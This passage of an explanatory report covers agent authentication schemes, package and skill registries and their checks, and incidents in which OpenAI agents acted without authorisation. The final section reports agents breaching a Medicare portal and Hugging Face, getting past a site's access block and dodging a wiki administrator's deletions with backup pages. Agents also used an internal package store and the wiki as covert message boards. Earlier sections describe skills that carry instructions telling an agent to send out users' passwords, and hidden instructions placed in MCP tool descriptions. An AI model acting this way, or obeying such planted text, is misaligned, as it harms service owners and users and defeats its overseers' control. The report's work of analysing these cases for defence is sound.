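4. The app sends the token with each request, and Google refuses anything the token doesn't cover.
5. The person can later cancel the token without changing the password.

Google can use an ordinary token to identify which app is calling and what it may do. The token doesn't usually show whether an AI agent is involved, which agent it is or what task the person gave it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes an extension to OAuth with three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and records what the user has allowed. A service that receives all three can check who is responsible for a request and whether it is within the user's limits.

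Unlike a calendar app, an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "sort out my trip to Leeds, but don't spend too much". A service can't enforce "too much", so South and colleagues also suggest translating such instructions into precise rules that software can apply and people can inspect. The translation may be wrong, and a user who doesn't read the rules won't notice. Loosemore considers this translation the truly new problem in delegation, and adds that a solution shouldn't require services to learn more about people than they need to.

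### The Personal Agent Protocol

On October 6, 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced the largest effort to put delegation into practice, the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists six other companies that were developing it with them: Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

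The Personal Agent Protocol's website calls the current situation "all or nothing" because a company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer can. The protocol lets companies and customers choose something in between. A hotel, for example, could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and take a booking only with the guest's approval.

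To take part, the hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a standard place on its website. An agent reads the file to learn how to start a session and what the hotel offers, which may include an API, ordinary web pages or the hotel's own agent. If the task requires an account, the guest signs in on the hotel's page through OAuth and decides whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. The guest or the hotel can withdraw the permission later.

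The protocol could remove one of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that Meta stores customers' passwords, because it lets a customer sign in without giving the agent's operator a password. But companies may also let agents sign in with the customer's password, in which case the risk remains.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the protocol for both agents and companies. The software gives the user a different ID at each company, so a hotel and a pharmacy can't use the IDs to discover that they share a customer. With each request, the agent must also send fresh proof that it holds the key belonging to its token, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it.

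In the protocol's first draft, customers could give an agent only read-only or write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from poppy.md, an independent site that follows the protocol. A hotel guest who let an agent change a breakfast order might therefore also have let it cancel the whole stay, unless the hotel asked for separate approval.

The protocol has developed quickly, and its versions aren't all compatible. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that version 1.0 was out by mid-November, that the project had more than 100 design partners, and that Muse now looks for a poppy.json file on every site it visits. Sierra says all Shopify shops publish one automatically. But on November 17, the three Shopify shops that PyTorchKR checked were still using version 0.4, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't have used their files.

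It is also unclear how widely agents will adopt the protocol. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined at its launch, as BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* notes, even though Sierra's head, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI's board. Amazon was not among the companies named either, and shops that want to keep agents out have little reason to adopt a protocol for admitting them.

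In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept whatever permissions a company or agent recommends, so whoever sets the defaults will have a good deal of power. He also points out that a protocol can determine who gets access without settling "who answers when the agent gets it wrong".

### What Visa and Mastercard add

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay start from the payment instead of the account. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how both use Web Bot Auth. An agent's developer registers with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key in its directory. A shop that trusts Visa can then recognise Visa-registered agents without vetting each developer itself.

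Both systems label the signature to show whether the agent is browsing or paying. A shop could let every registered agent look at prices but apply stricter rules at checkout. The agent must also include a nonce, a single-use random value that the general Web Bot Auth draft only recommends.

The systems also let a shop link the agent to a particular consumer, so the shop can recognise a regular customer. The shop can also tell the agent how it expects to be paid, such as through an ordinary guest checkout or with a network token, a substitute for the card number.

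The signature alone doesn't link the agent to a consumer. In Lohe and Allen's sample request from an agent browsing for a Visa cardholder, the headers identify only the agent's key, so information about the cardholder has to be sent separately. The sample also uses the general Web Bot Auth label, although the checks described later in the same post require a special label for browsing.

Visa's system and the Personal Agent Protocol mostly do different jobs, so a shop could reasonably want both. In *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, poppy.md (2026) describes Visa's system as proof of an agent's identity, and the Personal Agent Protocol as a way to show that the customer has allowed the agent to use an account, and to what extent. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, calls the two systems rivals and reports that Stripe and Shopify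 support both. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, PYMNTS (2026) doubts that any single protocol will win and warns shops against waiting for one.

### Buying one pair of shoes

A British customer living in the United States asks a cloud-hosted agent to buy road running shoes in size 9 for no more than $100. The agent's developer has registered it with Visa, and the shop uses Cloudflare. The purchase might go as follows:

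| Stage | What happens | What the shop can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The user authorises | The customer adds a card to the agent and gives it the instruction | Nothing yet, because only the agent's operator has the instruction |
| The agent browses | It requests the shop's pages with a signature and the label for browsing | Visa has registered this agent |
| The agent pays | It sends a new signature with the label for paying, the payment details and a link to the cardholder | The same agent is making a payment linked to this cardholder |
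| Cloudflare checks | It confirms that the signature is genuine, current and unused, and has the right label | Nobody has copied or forged the signed request |
| The bank decides | It approves or declines the $90 charge | The shop will normally be paid |

Lohe and Allen mention the customer's instructions among the things a shop may need to know, but all the checks they describe concern the signature. The signature would have been just as valid if the agent had chosen a $300 pair. Someone other than the shop would have had to enforce the $100 limit, such as the agent's operator or a bank that had issued a payment token with a cap.

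In this case the agent makes a smaller mistake. The customer meant a British size 9, which is about an American 10, but the agent orders an American 9, and the shoes are too small. The customer did ask for shoes, the price is within the limit, and every check succeeds.

The customer will probably bear the loss unless the shop accepts returns. Most American states have a law that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit is unlikely to apply to someone who gave the agent the card and told it to buy shoes. In the European Union, the customer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days but may have to pay to send the shoes back.

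The customer could also seek compensation from the agent's operator, which is best placed to prevent such mistakes. It could have had the agent ask which size system the customer meant. Whether the customer would recover anything depends on the operator's terms and consumer law, and few people would go to court over $90.

A record of the instruction would help settle the dispute, but it wouldn't decide who should pay. The customer can say "size 9" obviously meant a British 9, and the operator can reply that it was reasonable to assume an American size in an American shop. Two people could have the same argument if one had sent the other to buy the shoes.

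Asking the customer to approve the final order would prevent some of these disputes. In the software that Charles describes, a company can propose an action with important consequences, and the customer approves that exact version of it. The customer would then see "US size 9" before the agent paid. If the shop later changed the price or the size, the approval would no longer match the order.

Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still on the Personal Agent Protocol's roadmap in November, according to PyTorchKR. A signed approval would give a shop much better evidence of what the customer had agreed to. It would also weaken the customer's case against the operator if the customer approved the wrong size by mistake.

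### Limits on the action itself

All these methods depend on agents announcing themselves. Loosemore's proposal, Know Your Agent, is also meant to work when they don't. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service checks the evidence and keeps a record. Before any action with serious consequences, the service also applies limits, whoever seems to be acting.

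Those limits could include a spending cap, a new request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. A bank that asks a customer to confirm an unusual payment doesn't need to know whether the customer, an agent or a thief filled in the form.

A spending cap works equally well against all three. If a shop asks the customer to confirm any order over $100 and any spending beyond $200 a day, a hijacked agent can spend at most $200 that day before the shop asks. The daily limit is essential because the order limit alone wouldn't stop an agent from placing 50 orders of $100.

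Confirmation is more difficult, because a local agent that controls the customer's browser may be able to click "yes" itself when the shop asks "are you sure?" The shop has to send the request somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a banking app on another device that requires a fingerprint. Services should also ask for confirmation only when an action is unusual or hard to reverse, so that customers keep reading the requests.

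Some tools already set limits at this level. WriteGuard, which Cloudflare introduced in August 2026, gives companies finer control over risky actions that agents take through MCP servers, according to Jones and colleagues. A company could use such controls to let an agent read customer records but not delete them.

Loosemore's briefing is less consistent about agents that carry no evidence. Its diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but in the text Loosemore expects many agents to arrive without a signature, through a customer's ordinary session. The rule can only apply to a separate channel for agents that identify themselves. On the main website, it would shut out nearly every human customer, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests.

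Limits on actions, such as confirmations and spending caps, remove most of the need to recognise agents when the goal is to protect a customer's account from a large loss. They are also fairer to people who use screen readers or unusual browsers, because a false alarm leads to an extra question instead of a block. They can't protect a news site that loses advertising money when agents read its articles, because they can't sensibly restrict reading.

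They also don't help much when the problem is the number of small, lawful actions. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were behind those objections, and he found no evidence yet of agents flooding public services on their own. Residents had every right to file the objections, and a strict cap would have taken that right away. He accepts that Know Your Agent won't solve this problem, and says public bodies also need better ways to measure and handle work that AI has helped to create.

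A service also needs to recognise agents to find the cause of a widespread mistake. If an update to a popular agent made it confuse British and American shoe sizes, thousands of customers might each receive one wrong pair. Each order would be within the agent's limits, so a shop that couldn't tell which orders came from that agent would see only an unexplained rise in returns.

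## Does review before publication catch harmful packages, apps and agent tools?

A harmful package does the same damage whether a person or an agent installs it, so a registry that stops it before release protects both without having to tell them apart. Registries have more reason to check packages when agents use them, because an agent can pick and install a package in seconds with nobody watching. Agents also make checking harder, because anyone can now have one write and publish software.

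Careful human review works only on a small scale. A person looks at every package on CRAN, the registry for the statistics language R, according to *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), which compares 25 registries. CRAN holds about 30,000 packages, while npm holds 5.7 million. GitHub, which runs npm, said in April 2026 that developers publish over 30,000 packages to npm each day, so human reviewers would have to check about as many packages every day as CRAN holds in total.

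Software written by AI is also harder to judge. The owner of lib.rs, an independent guide to Rust packages, writes in *Wild growth of crates (lib.rs website)* that extensive tests and documentation used to be a sign of a careful author, but AI can now produce any amount of both. Nearly a third of all Rust packages had appeared in the previous six months, too many to check by hand. Ranking newcomers lower would help but would favour "an old clique" of established authors.

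The table compares package registries, an app store and two stores of tools for agents.

| Store | Who may publish | What it checks, and when | How removal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Anyone with a free account | Scans for malware before release | npm takes the package down and may put an empty placeholder under its name |
| PyPI | Anyone with a free account and a second login step | Checks for misleading names when a project starts, and investigates malware reports after release | PyPI quarantines the package, then removes it |
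| Apple's App Store | Members of Apple's paid developer programme | Reviews every app and update before release | Apple withdraws the app from the store |
| ClawHub, for agent "skills" | Anyone with a GitHub account | Runs three scanners and an AI model before listing | ClawHub withdraws the skill, but installed copies remain |
| MCP Registry, for servers that agents connect to | Anyone who controls the account or web domain in the server's name | Checks that control before listing | The registry hides the entry, but the server may keep running |

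### Publishing without a stored password

Build systems publish most new versions of popular packages. When a developer marks a version as ready, a service such as GitHub Actions tests the code, packs it and sends it to the registry. A build system can't press a security key, so registries let it log in with a token, which is in effect a stored password. Some tokens never expired, and anyone who copied one could publish as the developer.

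A worm called Shai-Hulud exploited this on npm in September 2025. Its code ran on each computer that installed an infected package and searched for tokens. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the token owner's packages, which spread the worm to more computers.

Trusted publishing does away with the stored token:

1. The developer tells the registry which code repository and which build procedure may publish the package.
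2. When that build runs, the build service gives it a signed, short-lived credential that names the repository and the procedure.
3. The build presents the credential to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature and compares the names with the developer's settings. If they match, it accepts the package.

The developer's laptop then holds no publishing token for a thief to steal. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025, two months before the worm. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use it and that it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded in the past year. RedMonk (2026), a software analyst firm, finds that every major programming language registry is moving towards it.

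npm also restricted the tokens that remained. From November 2025, it stopped issuing the old permanent kind and limited others that can publish to 90 days, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). Since June 2026, it has locked the accounts of important publishers for 72 hours after a change of email address, so that the real owner has time to notice a thief.

### When attackers take over the build

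Trusted publishing shows which build a package came from, but not whether someone tampered with the build. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for web developers, without stealing a stored token. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that sets security standards for builds, explains the attack:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured test ran their code with the project's own permissions.
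2. That code put altered files in a cache that several of the project's builds shared.
3. The official release build later loaded those files.
4. The attackers' code copied the short-lived credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish.

npm attaches a signed record, called provenance, that names the repository and build behind a package. The malicious releases carried valid records, and everything in them was true. SLSA argues that stricter separation between builds would have blocked this attack, but accepts that no build record can show whether the code is what its developers intended. GitHub has since stopped less trusted jobs from changing the shared cache.

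Attackers can also manipulate developers. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) makes this point about Axios, a widely used npm package that attackers compromised earlier that year. If a developer approves a malicious change, the official build will publish it.

### Adding a person and a scanner

npm's main answer to stolen credentials is staged publishing, which it introduced in May 2026. A build uploads the new version to a holding area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. With this in place, TanStack's attackers could only have added their packages to a queue.

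Staged publishing began as an option, but npm is making it hard to avoid. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that trusted builds can now stage packages by default but can publish directly only if developers specifically allow it. Tokens that skip the second login step will lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

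An agent that maintains software can therefore use a token to prepare a release, but a person must approve it before publication unless the project lets its trusted build publish without approval. Approval helps only if the maintainer looks at the release first, which is less likely when an agent prepares ten a day.

None of these npm rules depends on whether an AI wrote the code. The main registry for the Julia language has a policy against packages whose AI-written code nobody has reviewed. Its maintainers hold the person who submits a package responsible for it, but they don't ban all use of AI, because they couldn't enforce such a ban.

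On July 28, 2026, npm announced that it would scan new packages before anyone could install them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, holds it for human review or blocks it. Publishers may be able to appeal a block.

npm was already scanning every package after release. In April, GitHub said that it found malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day, and that a person confirmed each case because even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers daily. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that people can't confirm so many cases within five minutes, so npm must now be blocking packages automatically. That doesn't quite follow, since npm can hold a doubtful package for longer.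 But npm hasn't said how often it blocks one without a person's agreement.

Security researchers publish tools that resemble malware, such as programs that test for weak passwords. npm now asks them to declare such packages and explain their legitimate use. The declarations are meant to help npm recognise honest packages, which is where an automatic scanner most needs help. They can serve that purpose even though, as OpenSourceMalware objects, attackers won't file them and the paperwork falls on honest people. More harshly, a declared package can never drop the label, even if its author removes the risky code.

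npm's scan will probably catch copied malware more easily than malware from a patient attacker. An attacker can publish a harmless first version, wait until people depend on it and add the malicious part weeks later. npm scans the later version too, but the attacker can have it fetch the harmful code from another website only when it runs.

### Agents that choose their own packages

A developer who needs a package usually looks at a few and picks one that other people use, but a coding agent may pick a name from memory and install it immediately. If the agent invents a name, an attacker can register it and wait for another agent to make the same mistake, an attack known as slopsquatting.

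Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names in a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and looked for package names that weren't in the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

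*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same programming questions in April 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed. But the best of the five did no better than the best model in the earlier study.

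All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious registration could catch users of several companies' models. Attackers have been slow to exploit this. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, but people registered about 1% of the names on it and about 1% of a comparison group that nobody had published. At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware, though researchers may have made others to protect the names. The two groups of names were too small to rule out that publishing the list had a modest effect.

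Registries can refuse such names in advance. PyPI told Churilov that of the more than 100 shared Python names it had received, its naming rules and list of prohibited names left only 41 open to registration. This is a rare case where an outsider's list gives a rough measure of what a check before publication would stop.

The study tested single answers, not agents that can look up a package before installing it, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. An agent that tries to install an invented package name normally gets an error and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the attacker's code may then run wherever the agent is working, which could expose the company's data.

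An agent can also choose a real package that is harmful. In February 2026, a code change to a cryptocurrency trading program, credited partly to Claude Opus, added a package that looked harmless but depended on another that stole secrets, according to VPN Central's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent*. The credit doesn't show whether Claude or the developer picked the package. Either way, checking that the package existed would not have helped.

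npm has reduced what a bad choice can do immediately. Many packages run a script during installation, which is how Shai-Hulud spread. Version 12 of npm's installer turns these scripts off unless the developer approves them. The malicious code can still run later, when the program uses the package, but the agent or a scanner has some time to catch it first.

### Apple's review queue

Apple's reviewers also have much more software to review. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, the App Store gained nearly 600,000 new apps in 2025, up 30% from 2024, and 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier (Tilley, 2026, *The Vibe Coding Effect*). TweakTown (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at about 560,000, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter, over a third more than in the first.

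The growth coincides with the arrival of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. AppleInsider's *Vibe coding significantly boosted App Store review submissions in 2025* points out that the figures don't show how developers made their apps. The figures include only apps that passed review, so they don't show how many Apple rejected.

Reports of App Store review times differ. Apple says it handles about 200,000 submissions a week, with an average review time of 1.5 days and 90% reviewed within 48 hours, according to *App Store Submissions Surge 84 Percent* (techandbusinessorg.vercel.app). *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%* (Small, 2026) reports that approval times have grown from 24 hours to as many as 30 days. Both can be true, because the remaining 10% amounts to 20,000 submissions a week, and some of those could wait a month even though a typical developer doesn't.

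At that rate, Apple receives about 2.6 million submissions in a quarter, or 11 for every new app that appeared in early 2026. Most submissions must therefore be updates, repeat attempts or apps that Apple rejects. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* (2026) reports that Apple is turning to AI to help its reviewers keep up. Review speed doesn't show whether the reviews are good, and Apple's figures don't include how many harmful apps get through.

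### Apps that make apps, and agents that use them

Apple has acted against apps that generate other apps, though it has no general ban on apps written by AI. Its guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading code that changes what they do. The rule is older than coding agents and protects the review process, since a developer could otherwise get a harmless app approved and then turn it into something else.

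App builders are designed to run code that Apple hasn't reviewed. A user describes a program in a sentence and runs it minutes later, long after Apple reviewed the builder itself. Apple has restricted the mobile app of Replit, a coding service, and has removed and restored another builder, Anything, several times in one month. This isn't perfectly consistent, because Apple allows web browsers, which also run code it has never seen. But Apple tightly limits what code in a browser can do, and it could do the same for app builders.

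Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to tell people and get their permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI.

Phones also limit what an agent can do inside other apps. The iPhone keeps apps separate, so an agent from an outside company can't press buttons in a banking app. It can use only the actions that the bank's developers have made available to the system. Android has a feature, meant for disabled people, that lets some apps read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Google makes developers explain why they need it, because thieves use it to operate victims' banking apps.

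Google's largest recent change is a plan to verify app developers' identities. In August 2025, it announced that Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would require verification from September 2026, even for apps from outside Google's store. Google later promised a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers. Like a signed web request, a verified identity makes it easier to ban a developer after an offence, but doesn't show that an app is safe.

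### Stores of skills for agents

A skill teaches an agent to do a particular task. Its main file contains instructions in ordinary language, and other files may contain programs for the agent to run. ClawHub is the main store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Attackers uploaded skills that imitated popular ones and inflated their download counts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026) reports that some of these skills showed a fake error message and asked the user to paste a command. The command installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Researchers named the campaign ClawHavoc.

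*SoK* (2026) reports that 91% of the malicious skills contained instructions meant to make the agent help with the attack. For example, a skill can include a plain-English instruction to find the user's passwords and send them to a certain address. An antivirus program that looks for malicious code may not flag that instruction.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills after publication with antivirus software and an AI model (*SkillProbe*, 2026). According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by the end of May it was checking skills before listing them. Researchers also scanned the store independently. One of these studies, *Technical Report* (2026), checked some of its results by hand and found that attackers often uploaded many copies of the same skill.

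| Audit | Sample | Method | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, about February 1, 2026 | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Security company's audit | 341 malicious (12%) | *ASTELD* |
| Follow-up count | Over 10,700 ClawHub skills | Wider scan | At least 824 malicious (about 8%) | *ASTELD* |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | ClawHub, sample size not given | Traced skills to publishers | At least 1,184 malicious, from 12 accounts | *Towards Secure Agent Skills* |
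| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Search for exposed passwords and keys | 283 exposed them (7%) | *SoK* |
| Scan with manual checks | An archived copy of ClawHub | Automated scan, then people confirmed some results | 76 confirmed malicious, not a total | *Technical Report* |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | Code analysis and an AI model | 26% had a security flaw | *SkillProbe* |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, May 31 | 67,453 ClawHub skills | Three scanners and an AI model | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (38%) | Koc and colleagues |

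The audits' 26% and 12% figures can't be compared, because the first counts skills with security flaws, which may be honest mistakes, and the second counts malicious skills. Sources also disagree about who counted 824 malicious skills. *ASTELD* credits the figure to the security company Bitdefender, while Koc and colleagues describe it as Koi's own update.

Malicious skills fell from 12% of ClawHub's store to 0.3% in four months, but the new checks can't explain all of the drop. The store grew so fast that the 341 malicious skills Koi found would have made up only 0.5% of it by the end of May, even if ClawHub had removed none of them. Koi also did its count at the height of an attack, and the 0.3% figure is based on verdicts from an AI model that may have missed some malicious skills.

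The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of the skills that at least one of them flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which runs files through about 70 antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests, flagged only 14 of the malicious skills but three-quarters of the suspicious ones.

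VirusTotal's 150 out of 206 isn't an independent catch rate, because the model that gives the final verdict sees the scanners' results. The paper, written by employees of ClawHub's operator and NVIDIA, acknowledges that only human judgements could settle the disputed cases and says that some will be added. It also argues that a store shouldn't admit or reject a skill based on one scanner alone. Over a third of all skills are marked suspicious, so blocking every skill with a warning would remove much of the store's catalogue.

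### The registry of MCP servers

The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists servers that connect agents to outside tools. It stores each server's description and a pointer to it, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or the owner's machines. At launch, publishers had to prove they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, so a stranger couldn't list a server under Stripe's domain. The registry left code scanning to others.

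Checking who owns a server stops impostors but not a dishonest owner. An agent reads a server's descriptions of its tools to learn how to use them, and Koc and colleagues cite attacks that hide instructions to the agent in those descriptions. The owner can also change a description after people have come to trust the server. A check when the server is listed can't prevent such a change if the server runs on the owner's machines.

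Koc and colleagues also cite an earlier study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. It found the same weakness, since developers could change how an add-on worked after Amazon had approved it. A store could reduce the risk by periodically rechecking listed servers, or an agent could ask its user for approval whenever a description changed.

### Which checks have measured effects

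Two-factor authentication, trusted publishing, build records and verified developer names establish who published something or where it came from. The available figures measure how many publishers use these safeguards, not how many attacks they prevent. The safeguards can also help outsiders spot an attack. GitHub notes that if a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, outsiders investigate whether an attacker published the new version.

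Scans before release could prevent the most harm, since nobody can install what a registry never releases. But, as OpenSourceMalware complains, npm hasn't published what share of malware its scan catches, how many legitimate packages it blocks or how long appeals take. Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, was more careful. It ran its new checks throughout February 2026 without blocking anything, so that it could find and reduce false alarms before enforcing the checks (The Hacker News, 2026).

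The figures are better for removal after release. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. These times exclude how long the malware was available before someone reported it. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to AI models, and the malicious versions had 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined them, according to *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026).

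Most malicious packages do far less damage than that. The Rust registry has stopped writing a blog post about each one it removes, because the vast majority showed no sign of real use (Harvey, 2026, *crates.io*). The number of packages a registry blocks is therefore a poor measure of the harm it prevents, since one compromised version of LiteLLM can do more harm than 1,000 fakes that nobody installs.

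Some rules are worth adopting before anyone can measure their benefit because they disrupt so few developers. PyPI used to let developers add files to a release of any age, so an attacker could have added malware to one that people had trusted for years. It now rejects new files after 14 days. PyPI knew of no such attack, but when it checked whom the rule would affect, it found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had used late uploads to support the newest version of Python (PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

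Waiting before installing a new version also takes little effort, and the TanStack attack suggests that it would work. InfoQ (2026) reports that outsiders noticed the malicious releases within about 20 minutes. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has waited until a version is at least three days old before proposing it to developers, except for security fixes. Coding agents could follow the same rule when they choose packages. The delay helps only if researchers and scanners examine new versions during those three days.

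## What shared services saw and did when agents caused harm

By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI models took unauthorised actions, several of which affected outside services. These cases are an early test of whether shared services can oversee agents. OpenAI ran many of the agents in its own training and tests, so it was both the model's developer and the agent's operator.

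A website that an agent attacks always meets three of the six conditions for a useful choke point. The agent has to come to the site, the owner may refuse any client, and the owner has an obvious reason to. The cases therefore mainly test the other three: whether the service could see what was happening, whether it acted in time, and whether the agent could get around a refusal.

### The Medicare portal

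Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a website of Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent got into that website.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

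| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
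| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know by about this date | 92 |

Nothing in this timeline suggests that Services Australia noticed the agent before OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked daily. The agency could have answered faster, but it was responsible for only five of the 88 days that passed before it confirmed the flaw.

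The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

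*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were good but weren't designed to identify a new kind of incident. As a result, the wider questions this incident raised reached the right people late.

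The health institute kept the agent out of its non-public data, and the agent then went to Services Australia. When one service refuses an agent, other services are still exposed. The institute could have warned Services Australia if it had noticed the attempt, but the warning would have helped only if it had arrived before the agent did.

### Hugging Face notices an intruder

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, did much better at noticing an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

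According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. By then the intruder had spent more than two and a half days inside, as The Record reports, and had obtained some private data.

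Hugging Face could see what the intruder was doing and suspected an AI agent. But it didn't know which model the agent used or who was running it, so it couldn't ask the operator to shut the agent down. It published what it knew on July 16.

Fortune (2026) writes that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face made that statement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI received a security alert on July 19 about unusual activity in its own systems. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 21.

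Signed requests probably wouldn't have identified the operator sooner. An operator can sign the traffic it knows about, but these agents had reached the internet in ways OpenAI hadn't intended and were using other people's credentials.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal store of software packages, which they had been using as a message board. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store and cleared the messages without understanding their significance. The store was a shared service, much like a private package registry. Its managers were responding to an outage, and heavy load can show that something is wrong without showing what the agents are trying to do.

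OpenAI has since concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on those tests. OpenAI reached this conclusion after improving the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so they might do less well on a new kind.

The same agents also used accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI counted four accounts on four services and said it would "notify service owners directly". One case involved a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. Modal said the flaw was in the customer's code and its own infrastructure was not affected, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A notice to the service's owner may therefore not reach the person who can fix the problem unless the owner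 passes it on.

### Refusals that failed

An agent may keep trying after a website blocks it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that tried to get hospital bed data from a government statistics website. The site blocked its request, but the agent eventually got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data. The question of whether this was "ethical" came up repeatedly in its written reasoning.

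OpenAI had a record of this reasoning, but an automated grader it used to mark the agent's work didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

The administrator of a German wiki also tried to stop OpenAI's agents from using it as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the administrator was already deleting their pages on June 19. One agent worked out the order of the deletions and made a backup page that would last longer.

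Outside researchers later found related traffic from OpenAI's network addresses and from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. Such traffic is much weaker evidence than a signature, but it was enough to point to OpenAI as the operator. OpenAI still stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

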